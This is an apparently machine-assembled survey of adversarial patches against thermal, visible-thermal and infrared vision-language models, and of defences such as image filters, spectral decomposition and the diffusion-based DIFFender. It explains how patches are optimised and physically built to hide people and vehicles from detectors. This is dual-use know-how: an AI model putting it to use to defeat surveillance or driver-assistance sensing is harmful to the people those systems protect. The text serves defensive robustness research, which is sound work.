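# Adversarial patches against defended infrared and multimodal models

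## Adversarial patches, thermal cameras and multimodal models

An adversarial patch is a localised pattern or object that causes a computer-vision model to fail when it appears in front of the camera. Its designer finds the pattern by optimisation, using a program that tries many versions, measures how badly each one disturbs the model's output, and keeps refining the most damaging. For example, a pedestrian detector fails to detect a person wearing a successful patch. An older kind of adversarial example changes every pixel of an image file too slightly for a human to notice. A patch changes only one region, but the designer can change that region as much as they like, so a patch can be a physical object as well as an edit to an image file.

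Researchers first studied patches on ordinary photographs and video. Detectors also use images from thermal infrared cameras, which record the heat radiation objects give off, in applications such as night surveillance and driver assistance. The first physical attack on a thermal detector dates from 2021, and work on defences began in 2023.

That work now covers three kinds of model. A thermal detector takes a thermal image and returns boxes around the people or vehicles in it. An RGB-T model takes a visible-light (RGB) image together with a thermal image of the same scene. Some designs merge the two early in the processing, others midway or late, and *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports attacks on all of these as well as on pairs of separate detectors. An infrared vision-language model describes a thermal image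 in words. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe it as a visual encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers, joined to a language component, which turns those numbers into a label, a caption or an answer to a question. They built theirs by adapting general models such as CLIP and LLaVA, which were trained on natural images, to infrared ones. A detector that fails misses a box, while a vision-language model may describe something that is not there. For example, one of their patched images of a person was labelled "zebra" with a probability of 91.8%.

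### The attacker's objective

Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, write the attacker's problem as a maximisation:

p* = argmax over p of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ J( f(A(p, x)), y ) ]

Here x is an image, y gives the true locations of the people in it, A(p, x) is the image with patch p applied, and f is the detector. J is a loss that grows as the detector's output gets further from y, and E is the average over the images the attacker expects the camera to produce. The attacker wants the patch that makes the detector most wrong on average, and can change only p, not the detector's weights.

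A physical patch never meets the camera in exactly the pose that the computation assumed. Attackers therefore add a second average, over random rotations, sizes, brightness levels and noise, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, minimised

(1/N) Σᵢ Eₜ [ f_obj( x̃ᵢ,ₜ ) ]

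where N is the number of pedestrians in the data, x̃ᵢ,ₜ is the patched image of pedestrian i under a random transformation t, and f_obj is one particular score that the detector produces. The extra average usually costs some strength in any single view and buys a patch that keeps working as the view changes.

That score is the objectness score. Detectors of the YOLO family, the usual target in this field, give each candidate box a position, an objectness score for whether it contains any object, and a class score for what the object is. Software then discards every box whose confidence falls below a threshold. An attacker could change the class score, so that a person is labelled a bicycle, or lower the objectness score until no box remains. Simen Thys and colleagues showed in 2019, on visible-light person detectors, that lowering objectness works better, and according to Strack and colleagues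 the leading infrared attacks use the same approach. Lowering objectness also suits the attacker's purpose, because even a mislabelled box alerts a guard or a braking system to an obstacle.

A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for one person, so the attack has to suppress all of them. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2023) does this by lowering the highest score among the candidate boxes until every box scores below the threshold. Its attack, the adversarial infrared patch (AIP), is one of the two standard test cases for infrared defences. The other is *HOTCOLD Block* (HCB; Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which also minimises objectness.

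### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, so it can compute a gradient, which shows how to change each element of the patch to raise the loss fastest. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the results, so it must search by trial, scoring a population of candidate patches and generating new ones from the best. AIP uses gradients, while HCB searches by trial, partly because its patches consist of on-off choices, which have no useful gradient.

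Some tests fall between these two. Hu and colleagues gave their attacker the visual encoder's outputs but no weights or gradients. They describe this as less access than a white-box attacker has, but more than a customer of a commercial service would have.

An attacker without access to the real target can also optimise a patch on a substitute model and hope that it works on the target. In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this against visible-infrared vehicle detectors. Their patch succeeded on 57.5 to 70.4% of vehicles when they optimised it on the detector under test, and on 45.2 to 57.4% when they optimised it on a different one. Keeping the model secret helped the defender somewhat, but the patch still hid about half of the vehicles.

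Suppose the defender passes every image through a cleaning step g before it reaches the detector f. A static attack optimises the patch without g, using J(f(A(p, x)), y), and g is applied only in the final test. An adaptive attack includes g in the optimisation, using J(f(g(A(p, x))), y). An attacker can have complete white-box access to f and still run a static attack. If that attack fails, the defence has been shown to stop patches made without knowledge of it, but an attacker who learned of the defence might still succeed, and that is normally the case that matters for a security measure.

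Patches also differ in how many images they are made for. A universal patch is one pattern, optimised over many images and reused on all of them. A per-image patch is fitted to a single picture, including the person's pose, so it should be stronger on that picture but much harder to use in practice, because the person moves. Researchers do not apply the distinction consistently. Strack and colleagues list HCB as universal, whereas *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes its own universal cold patch, classes HCB and every earlier infrared attack in its comparison as specific to single instances. That includes the 2021 attack, even though its objective, quoted above, averages over all N pedestrians. There is no dispute that AIP is per-image, as Strack and colleagues tested it on 97 images with 97 different patches.

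### How studies measure success

Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real people it finds. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. A box normally counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A higher AP is better for the defender.

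Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attack works. It is easier to understand than AP, but the two measures can give very different results. In the HCB tests on DETR, a detector built on the transformer architecture, AP fell from 94.2% to 65.1% while ASR was only 4.5%. DETR still detected nearly everyone it had detected before the attack. AP can fall in such a case because false boxes also lower it, as do correct boxes that drop in the confidence ranking.

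A larger difficulty is that each study decides for itself what "works" means.

| Study | What counts as a success | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|
| HCB, Wei and colleagues | The detector no longer finds the person | People it found without the patch |
| AIP, Wei and colleagues | The person goes undetected; threshold 0.5 in the main physical tests | Digital tests: images on which the detector was already highly confident |
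| CDUPatch, Long and colleagues | Drop in the number of detections above 0.5 | Objects detected in clean images |
| Universal cold patch, Hu and colleagues | Confidence falls below 0.5 | Targets detected without the patch |
| *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* | No box with IoU of 0.5 and confidence of 0.6 | All target pedestrians, averaged over angles, distances and scenes |
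| Vision-language patch, Hu and colleagues | Any label except "person", out of 80 | Images to which the model gave "person" more than 0.50 |

The threshold alone can change a result by more than ten points. Long and colleagues tested their patch against the same detector and dataset at five thresholds, and ASR rose steadily from 64.0% at 0.3 to 75.6% at 0.7. They interpret the rise as greater effectiveness under stricter conditions, but a higher threshold makes the attack easier because an object needs a higher score to count as detected. For example, a patch that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.65 fails at a threshold of 0.6 but succeeds at 0.7. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) addresses this by reporting ASR as a curve over all thresholds, which few other studies do.

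The choice of test images also matters. The Fourier-shapes study uses about 120 pedestrians on whom the detector was most confident, so AP before the attack is 100%, and the digital AIP tests start from the same 100%. This keeps people the detector would have missed anyway from counting as successes for the patch. It also restricts the test to clear figures. Those may be harder to hide than blurred, distant ones, but the camera also captures the patch in full detail, so the net effect on ASR is hard to guess.

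Some of a patch's success comes from covering part of the body, which removes evidence the detector uses, whatever the pattern. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) simulates thermal clothing on three-dimensional models of people. Its optimised pattern reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 86.38%, compared with 38.19% for a random pattern and 4.65% for ordinary clothing with no attack. Without a baseline such as the random pattern, a published ASR doesn't separate the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of covering the body.

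Models that produce several outputs need further rules for what counts as a successful attack. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) counts an attack as successful only if the patch brings both the visible and the thermal detector below the threshold. Among visible-light studies, *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) has a middle grade, "partial success", for a box that covers less than half of the person. ASR figures can be used to rank attacks or defences only within a single study, where the detector, the images and the criterion stay fixed.

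### What a thermal camera records

The thermal cameras in this field mostly register radiation with wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, which objects at everyday temperatures emit by themselves, in full darkness as well as by day. The power that a surface emits per unit of area, summed over all wavelengths, is

M = ε σ T⁴

where T is the absolute temperature, σ a physical constant and ε the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material and its finish. Two surfaces at the same temperature can therefore look quite different, and one of low emissivity generally appears colder than it is. An attacker can change the thermal image by altering a surface's temperature or its emissivity, and ordinary printed colour does neither unless something else, such as sunlight, heats light and dark areas differently.

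The resulting image has one channel of grey values instead of three colour channels, and much less texture, since a patterned shirt at one temperature appears almost uniformly grey. Resolution is also low: the camera behind the widely used FLIR driving dataset has 640 × 512 pixels, and the one in the physical HCB tests had 160 × 120. In those tests the ASR was above 90% at one and two metres but fell to around 34% as the camera moved back, within a range of only four metres. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the camera, which could no longer resolve the shape of the blocks. Much of the digital testing avoids this problem by using only large images of people. The 2021 study, the HCB study and the defence study by Strack and colleagues all kept only people more than 120 pixels tall in the FLIR images, nearly a quarter of the height of the frame, so their digital results give little evidence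 about people farther away.

Heat also spreads between the heated or cooled elements and their surroundings and escapes into the air, which blurs sharp edges and makes the pattern drift over time (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *AdvDyn*). Materials that act through emissivity keep crisper edges, but each material supplies only one grey value, so a patch made from them has only two or three grey levels.

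Zhu and colleagues ran into these limits in their first attempt, which adapted a method for visible-light patches by converting the images to grey and optimising every pixel. On the computer, the patch lowered the detector's AP by 74.57%, but it was a field of fine grey noise that they saw no practical way to produce as heat. To make the attack physically possible, they replaced it with a patch that had roughly a thousandth as many adjustable numbers. This patch lowered AP by 64.12%, about ten points less than the first.

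### From heat sources to switchable patches

The replacement was a board carrying small heat sources. Each source appears to the camera as a round bright spot that fades from the centre along a Gaussian curve, so the patch can be modelled as a plain background plus a sum of identical spots. The program only had to choose the spots' positions. In recorded video, the finished board lowered AP by 34.48%, and a blank board of the same size lowered it by 14.91%. The digital version had lowered AP by almost twice as much. In both settings, a blank board alone produced more than two-fifths of the patch's effect.

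HCB replaced the board with a few warm or cold blocks worn on the body. The program chooses each block's position and which cells of a 3 × 3 grid it fills, with 512 possible combinations of cells at any given position. In the standard configuration, HCB reduced the AP of a YOLOv5 detector from 94.8% to 43.0%, with an ASR of 40.4%. Wei and colleagues also placed the same number of blocks of the same nominal size at random, without overlap, and reached an ASR of 23.9%. With more and larger blocks, both methods reached 77.8%, because the blocks covered so much of the body that optimizing their shape and position did not raise the success rate.

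AIP goes further in the same direction and uses a patch with one grey value throughout. If x is the clean image and x̂ the uniform grey of the covering material, the attacked image is

x_adv = x ⊙ (1 − M) + x̂ ⊙ M

where M is a mask of zeros and ones that marks the covered pixels, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask is all that the program optimises. Left alone it produces scattered dots, so Wei and colleagues added a term that rewards covered pixels for having covered neighbours, and the dots gather into one solid shape. The ASR in digital tests fell from 100% to 93.6% as a result, again a modest price for something buildable. Both the outline and the location proved necessary. With the right shape in random places, or the wrong shapes in the right place, the ASR was between 54 and 60%, and with neither it was zero.

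Unlike a fixed patch, AdvDyn lets the wearer adapt its pattern to the background. Chen, Zheng and colleagues developed it mainly at China's National University of Defense Technology. It is a grid of 24 cells whose emissivity responds to a small voltage, so changing the pattern doesn't require heating or cooling anything. Its optimisation pushes the detector's internal features for the person away from their usual values and towards those of the surrounding background, whereas HCB and AIP target only the final score.

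In digital tests, a fixed AdvDyn pattern cut the AP of a YOLOv5 detector from 98.28% to 37.77%, with an ASR of 81.18%. The abstract reports an ASR of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches in complex environments, but the physical result close to that figure came from a fixed patch designed for open country, which reached 91.18% there. A fixed patch designed for the city reached 80.43% in the city. The switchable device, showing the pattern that suited the scene, reached 82.35% in open country and 56.25% in the city. With the wrong pattern, it reached 68.63% and 41.67%. Switching therefore added about 14 points in each setting, but the device remained weaker than a fixed patch made for that setting. These tests used a detection threshold of 0.3, which makes evasion harder than the 0.5 or 0.7 used in the physical tests of AIP.

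Chen and colleagues also retested AIP in their own set-up, with the patch confined to the same region of the body as theirs, and measured an ASR of 23.66%, compared with 93.6% in the original paper. They used a different YOLO version, and the selection of images and the freedom to place the patch probably differed too. Methods also commonly do worse when tested by researchers proposing a rival. Given a gap of 70 points for the same attack, an ASR means little outside the test that produced it. A defence that "reduces AIP to 20%" would therefore have achieved a great deal in the original set-up but almost nothing in Chen and colleagues'.

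### What this means for the defender

Many defences developed for visible light use the dense, high-contrast texture of an optimised colour patch to locate the patch or blur it out. A thermal patch has almost none of this texture, which helps the attacker in one respect. When Wei and colleagues smoothed images before detection, the attack success rate of AIP fell only from 93.6% to 85.6%. They explain that the patch has the same value everywhere, so averaging its pixels changes nothing except at the edge. They describe no version of the attack re-optimised to withstand smoothing.

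However, the attacker has far fewer patterns to choose from. Strack and colleagues compared several patches on an undefended YOLOv5 detector. AP was 0.92 on clean images and 0.64 with a patch of random noise. HCB reduced it to 0.36, and a pixel-by-pixel patch of the visible-light kind, which nobody could build for a thermal camera, reduced it to 0.21. An attacker who needs a real object therefore seems to give up some of the possible damage. The amount is uncertain because the HCB result had a standard deviation of 0.14 over five repetitions and the test set held only 84 images. Because thermal patches are simple, Strack and colleagues concluded that a detector trained on enough crude random shapes may already be prepared for most of what an attacker can make. A switchable patch weakens that argument somewhat. Its 24 cells, with two states each, allow about 17 million patterns, and the wearer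 can switch patterns after the defender has studied the first.

Defences against these attacks fall into four families. Input purification alters the image before it reaches the model, to remove or weaken any patch. Adversarial training retrains the model on images that carry patches optimised against it, so that it learns to give the right answer despite them. Patch detection locates the patch and raises an alarm, masks the area or repairs it. Cross-checking compares evidence from a visible-light camera and a thermal camera, so that an attacker has to deceive both at once with the same object.

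## Cleaning the image before the model sees it

Input purification is the easiest of the four kinds of defence to install, because the defender does not need to retrain the detector or even know its weights. The cleaning program has to alter the image enough to weaken a patch it has never seen. If it also removes the evidence the detector uses to find people, the detector starts to miss people who wear no patch.

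### Simple filters

Five simple filters recur in the thermal studies. One is JPEG compression, which splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from an even grey to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, most coarsely for the finest patterns because people hardly notice them. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) examined JPEG as a defence against the older kind of attack, which changes every pixel slightly, and attributed the benefit mainly to the loss of fine detail (high-frequency content).

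Bit squeezing reduces the number of grey levels, for example from 256 to 64. Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with the average or the median of its neighbours. Pixel masking blanks out part of the image at random, in the hope of hitting the patch. Total variation minimisation looks for a new image z that stays close to the original x but has smaller differences between neighbouring pixels. It minimises

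‖z − x‖² + λ · TV(z)

where TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. The usual version of this defence also discards a random share of the pixels first, so that the program has to fill the gaps from their surroundings.

These filters mostly remove fine detail or faint differences, and a typical thermal patch has almost none of either. If a patch has one grey value throughout, as AIP does, any JPEG block inside it is uniform, and JPEG preserves uniform blocks almost exactly. Going from 256 to 64 grey levels shifts the patch by three levels at most, and smoothing changes only its edge. Total variation minimisation reduces the patch's contrast, but only weakly if the patch is large. For a square patch s pixels wide, lowering the contrast by δ adds about s²δ² to the squared-error term and takes about 4λsδ off the total variation term,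 so the best compromise is δ = 2λ/s, which halves when the patch's width doubles.

Earlier results on photographs were similar. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) found that bit squeezing did not work against localised attacks and that JPEG compression was not very effective. Smoothing helped somewhat, and the median filter did best.

*Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest comparison for thermal images. Wei, Kang and colleagues retrained two detectors on LLVIP, a dataset of paired visible and thermal street scenes. The detectors were YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them. They selected 128 thermal images in which the detector recognised the pedestrian with high confidence, and applied AIP and the unified patch, each covering about 15% of the person. They counted an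 attack as successful if confidence fell below 0.5. The table gives the percentage of pedestrians that each detector missed.

| Filter | No patch: YOLOv3 | No patch: Faster R-CNN | AIP: YOLOv3 | AIP: Faster R-CNN | Unified patch: YOLOv3 | Unified patch: Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 89.1 | 78.1 |
| Pixel masking | 0.8 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 85.2 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
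| Bit squeezing | 0.0 | 0.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 70.3 | 71.9 |
| JPEG compression | 1.6 | 2.3 | 83.6 | 85.9 | 62.5 | 74.2 |
| Spatial smoothing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 83.6 | 85.9 | 78.9 | 75.0 |
| Total variation minimisation | 10.2 | 6.3 | 73.4 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 47.7 |

Four of the five filters left AIP's success rate above 80% on both detectors. On YOLOv3, pixel masking stopped AIP from hiding three of the 128 people (each about 0.8 of a percentage point), and JPEG compression stopped it from hiding one. Total variation minimisation did more, especially on Faster R-CNN, but it also made YOLOv3 miss about one in ten people who wore no patch.

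The unified patch was more sensitive to filtering, at least on YOLOv3. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* retested the patch at different confidence thresholds and found an ASR of about 95% at 0.8 but only 10% at 0.6. This may explain the sensitivity, since many of the scores had fallen only slightly below 0.8 and a small disturbance could push them back above the threshold. The explanation is tentative because the patch still reached 89.1% at a threshold of 0.5 in the LLVIP test, so the two studies' versions of it were not equally strong.

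Other thermal attacks gave similar results. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, the simulated clothing had an ASR of 86.38%. Bit squeezing lowered it by 3.85 points, a median filter by 4.52, total variation minimisation by 6.19 and a single 20 × 20 mask at a random position by 7.31. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) reports that its stickers, which hide vehicles, had an ASR of 88.83 to 94.81% against five defences, four of them filters from this list. In the original AIP study, Wei and colleagues added random noise to the image. This lowered the ASR from 93.6% to 78.8%, a larger drop than smoothing gave.

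The LLVIP and clothing tests used static attacks, so most of the filters failed even against an attacker who knew nothing about them.

### Digital watermarking

A filter processes the whole image in the same way, although the patch covers only a small part of it. Jamie Hayes's 2018 digital watermarking defence tries to find the patch and repair only that area. The name comes from an analogy with removing a visible watermark from a photograph, and the defence does not add a watermark itself.

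The program first computes a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the model's output. A patch that dominates the output should appear as a dense cluster of influential pixels. Erosion then trims the edges of every group of influential pixels, so that isolated pixels disappear and only the cluster remains. Finally, the program uses inpainting to fill in the cluster from the surrounding image.

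The saliency step probably suits classifiers better than detectors. A classifier always returns a label, and the program can trace that label back to the pixels that produced it. When a patch successfully hides an object from a detector, there is no box to trace, so the defender has to work from scores that the detector would normally discard.

Some studies avoid the problem of finding the patch by telling the program where it is. This location-guided version shows how well the repair works when the search is perfect, which no defender can count on. Even with the location known, the universal cold patch of Hu and colleagues kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 66.09%. They explain that the patch is smooth and closely tied to the region of the body it covers, so inpainting can remove part of it without restoring the thermal cues underneath. The repair itself is therefore a weak point, because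 it fills the gap from the surrounding pixels and has no information about the torso that the patch concealed. The outcome depends on the model, though. Hu and colleagues report that on an infrared vision-language model, location-guided repair reduced the ASR of a different patch to 24.67%.

### Spectral decomposition

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) noted in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* that older frequency-based defences clean only the high-frequency part of an image, which is unlikely to remove the larger blocks of colour in a patch. Their method, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), searches for patches by measuring how brightness varies across the image at several scales, and uses the measurements to determine where to blur.

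ASD converts the image to grey and divides it into squares of 2 × 2 pixels. If the top row of a square is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the program computes

- horizontal detail: ½(b + d − a − c)
- vertical detail: ½(c + d − a − b)
- diagonal detail: ½(a + d − b − c)
- a scaled average: ½(a + b + c + d)

This is the Haar wavelet transform. The program combines the three details into a single intensity, the square root of the sum of their squares. It then repeats the calculation on the averages, so that the second round compares areas within 4 × 4 pixels and the third within 8 × 8. Wherever the intensity exceeds a threshold in any round, after some smoothing, the program marks the area and applies a Gaussian blur to it. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.17 in the first round and doubles with each further round.

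A patch's scale in the image depends on how far away its wearer stands. ASD therefore runs the detector on four versions of the image, the untouched original and versions processed with one, two and three rounds, and merges the boxes. This raises processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image.

An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it by using only greys or colours within a narrow range. Against such an attack, a standard Faster R-CNN with ASD had an AP of 58.78%, compared with 36.99% for the undefended detector under an ordinary attack. Zhang and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by pairing ASD with a detector that other researchers had trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. The pair had an AP of 88.00% against the strongest of three adaptive attacks. The detector alone had 55.46%, and adding a JPEG-based filter to it reduced this to 52.59%.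 On images without a patch, the pair had an AP of 96.12%. Its average across four adaptive patch and clothing attacks was 68.69%, nearly 22 points higher than the next best defence in the comparison.

Zhang and colleagues tested ASD only on visible-light data: photographs, videos and computer-rendered people in patterned clothes. It may well transfer poorly to thermal images, where patches can be uniformly dark or bright, because their argument for combining the two parts has a gap for such patches. They prove that a small change to the pixels produces only small wavelet details. They then infer the converse, that a patch with small details must be a small change to the pixels, which the specially trained detector can handle. But a uniform area has zero details however dark or bright it is, because a, b, c and d are equal and every difference above is zero.

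A uniform thermal patch tens of pixels wide would therefore register only along its edge. Blurring the edge would leave the dark area in place, and the outline of a warm person against a cold background might also exceed the threshold. Clothing covered in many small squares has more edges, so it should be easier to find. These are predictions from the formula, and a test on thermal images could contradict them.

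### Why ordinary diffusion purification fails on patches

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove random noise. After training on a very large collection of images, it can turn pure noise into a realistic picture over many small steps. DiffPure, a 2022 method, uses this ability as a defence. It adds a chosen amount of noise to the suspect image, then uses the model to remove the noise. If the noise is stronger than the attacker's changes, it obscures them, and the model restores only what looks natural.

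DiffPure works for faint changes spread over the whole image, but a patch can have as much contrast as anything else in the scene. Wei and colleagues applied DiffPure to patched photographs at several noise ratios, where 0 means no noise and 1 the maximum. The patch survived at 0.15 and 0.5, and the rest of the scene lost its structure at 0.7 and 0.9.

They did find that when they denoised the same image several times at intermediate noise, the results agreed closely over most of the scene but differed within the patch. They named this useful effect Adversarial Anomaly Perception. They tentatively suggest that the model has learned what natural images look like, and that an optimised patch is either far more complex than natural noise or out of place in its surroundings, so the model does not restore that area consistently.

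### How DIFFender works

DIFFender uses these disagreements to locate the patch, then uses the same diffusion model to paint over it. The conference version, *DIFFender* (2023), covered visible-light images, and Wei and colleagues extended it to thermal images in 2024. The diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, accepts a written prompt that steers its output. DIFFender processes each image as follows.

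1. It adds Gaussian noise at a ratio of 0.5.
2. It denoises the result twice, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt. To save time, it jumps to the finished image in a single step instead of the usual long sequence. The images are somewhat blurred, but the disagreement remains visible.
3. It subtracts one denoised image from the other, repeats the procedure three times and averages the differences.
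4. It applies a threshold to the average, which gives a mask of ones (patch) and zeros (everything else). It then smooths the mask and enlarges it slightly so that no rim of the patch remains.
5. It repaints the masked area with the full denoising sequence, guided by a second prompt such as "clean".

Steps 2 to 4 correspond to the formula

M̂ = Binarize( (1/m) Σᵢ ( x_aⁱ − x_bⁱ ) )

where M̂ is the estimated mask, x_aⁱ the image denoised with the prompt in repetition i, x_bⁱ the image denoised with the empty prompt, and m = 3. In practice the program compares the model's compressed internal versions of the images and uses absolute differences, so that positive and negative values do not cancel out.

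Hand-written prompts work, but tuning improves them. Wei and colleagues replaced the words of each prompt with 16 adjustable vectors and optimised these on only eight attacked images, all from one attack. The optimisation penalises a wrong mask and any differences between the repaired and clean images, both in their pixels and in the features a neural network extracts from them. In one test on photographs, tuning raised accuracy under attack from 77.9% to 88.3%. Accuracy was still 84.0% when the program left the masked area blank instead of repainting it, so most of the benefit in that test came from finding the patch.

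### The additions for thermal images

Thermal images made up only a small part of Stable Diffusion's training data, so the model can fill a masked area with content that belongs in a colour photograph, which spoils the thermal image. Thermal patches are also flat grey shapes that lack the complexity that makes a colour patch stand out, so the reasoning behind the original search applies less well. Wei and colleagues made three additions to deal with these differences.

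The first is the infrared domain constrained token, an invented "word" that means "infrared image" to the model. The program learns it from ten thermal images and sentence templates such as "a picture in the style of [token]". It searches for the vector v of 768 numbers that minimises

E [ ‖ ε − ε_θ( z_t, t, c(y) ) ‖² ]

Here z_t is the compressed thermal image after the program has added noise ε at step t, c(y) is the encoded sentence containing the token, and ε_θ is the model's estimate of the noise. The model's weights stay fixed, so training can lower the error only by making v capture what thermal images have in common. DIFFender then adds the token to both of its prompts. Removing the token restores the visible-light version, so the same program can work with both kinds of camera.

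Prompt tuning for thermal images also uses two new losses. The temperature non-uniformity correction loss is

L_TNC = 0.4 · L_uniform( I_r ) + 0.6 · L_detail( I, I_r )

where I is the clean image and I_r the repaired one. L_uniform measures how much grey values vary within a small window around each pixel, averaged over the image. It rewards repairs without abrupt spots of hot or cold. A completely blank image would score best on this term, so L_detail compares the repair with the clean image using a standard index of structural similarity. The published formula adds the similarity itself, which minimisation would push down. The intended term is presumably one minus the similarity.

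The infrared edge-aware loss emphasizes outlines because they are important in images with little texture. It uses the Sobel operator, a standard edge detector, to find the edges in the clean and repaired images, then measures how well the two sets overlap. Errors on edges have a weight of 0.7, and errors elsewhere have a weight of 0.3.

### Results on thermal images

On the 128 LLVIP images, DIFFender did far better than any of the simple filters. With YOLOv3, it lowered the ASR from 84.4% to 14.8% for AIP and from 89.1% to 10.2% for the unified patch. With Faster R-CNN, it lowered the ASR from 86.7% to 17.2% for AIP and from 78.1% to 19.5% for the unified patch.

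Some of the remaining failures may come from DIFFender rather than the patch. With DIFFender installed, YOLOv3 missed 7.0% of the pedestrians who wore no patch (nine out of 128), and Faster R-CNN missed 5.5%. This risk would apply to every image, whereas attacks are presumably rare. The miss rate could also be higher in ordinary use, because the test included only people whom the detector had originally recognised with high confidence.

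Wei and colleagues also removed the additions one at a time and measured the percentage of people that YOLOv3 missed:

| Version of DIFFender | No patch | AIP | Unified patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no infrared additions | 42.2 | 47.7 | 24.2 |
| Without the token | 22.7 | 27.3 | 24.2 |
| Token only when locating the patch | 19.5 | 20.3 | 21.9 |
| Token only when repainting | 14.8 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
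| Without the two new losses | 25.0 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Edge-aware loss only | 18.0 | 21.9 | 18.0 |
| Temperature loss only | 4.7 | 23.4 | 21.9 |
| Complete | 7.0 | 14.8 | 10.2 |

Without its infrared additions, DIFFender made the detector miss 42.2% of people in clean thermal images, so it was hardly usable on them. The token helped more with repainting the patch than with locating it, which fits the idea that the main danger was unsuitable content in the repaired area. The temperature loss did the most to protect clean images, and lowering the ASR further required the edge-aware loss.

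Strangely, the table shows that the original version missed 42.2% of people without a patch but only 24.2% of those wearing the unified patch. With 128 images, the margin of error on a figure such as 14.8% is about six points in either direction, too small to account for this 18-point gap. Perhaps the search marks something in every image and tends to mark the person when there is no patch. Wei and colleagues do not discuss the result.

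In physical tests, people wore the unified patch in front of a camera with YOLOv3. When they faced the camera, DIFFender lowered the ASR from 76.6% to 19.5%. The ASR fell from 65.6% to 24.2% at 15 degrees to either side, and from 53.9% to 28.9% at 30 degrees. As the person turned, the patch became less effective without DIFFender, but the ASR with DIFFender rose. DIFFender also lowered the ASR from 69.5% to 18.8% when distance varied and from 63.3% to 21.1% when posture varied. There is no matching figure for people without a patch, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures came from the repair itself.

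### Attackers who know about DIFFender

All of these thermal results come from static attacks. Wei and colleagues describe only AIP and the unified patch in their infrared experiments, both set up as in the original attack studies. Xingxing Wei also led the work on both attacks, so the defence has been tested only on thermal patches from its designers' earlier research. The eight images used for tuning came from a single attack, which the paper does not name. If it was AIP or the unified patch, the defence was tuned on one of the two attacks used to test it.

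The paper's evidence on adaptive attacks comes from photographs. Wei and colleagues used 512 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested two classifiers, the convolutional network Inception-v3 and the transformer Swin-S. The patch covered 5% of the image. The adaptive attacker used an approximation called BPDA for steps that give no useful gradient. The table shows the percentage of images each classifier still labelled correctly under two attacks, AdvP and LaVAN.

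| Defence | Inception-v3: no patch | Inception-v3: AdvP | Inception-v3: LaVAN | Swin-S: no patch | Swin-S: AdvP | Swin-S: LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 100.0 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| JPEG compression | 48.8 | 0.4 | 15.2 | 85.2 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Spatial smoothing | 72.7 | 1.2 | 14.8 | 86.3 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Digital watermarking | 87.1 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 88.3 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| DiffPure | 65.2 | 10.5 | 15.2 | 74.6 | 18.4 | 26.2 |
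| DIFFender | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 93.8 | 94.5 | 85.9 |

JPEG compression and watermarking left accuracy at about 1% or less against AdvP, almost the same as with no defence. DIFFender preserved most of the accuracy in all four tests, although SAC, which detects patches with a trained segmentation model, came within seven points of it each time.

However, DIFFender's figures may be too favourable. With Swin-S, accuracy was slightly higher under the AdvP attack than without any patch, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. This could mean that the defence is very strong, or that the attacker's approximate gradients did not guide the attack well. DIFFender adds fresh noise each time it runs, and an attacker would normally respond by averaging over many runs, as in expectation over transformation. Wei and colleagues do not describe such averaging, and they regard the randomness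 as one reason the method is robust.

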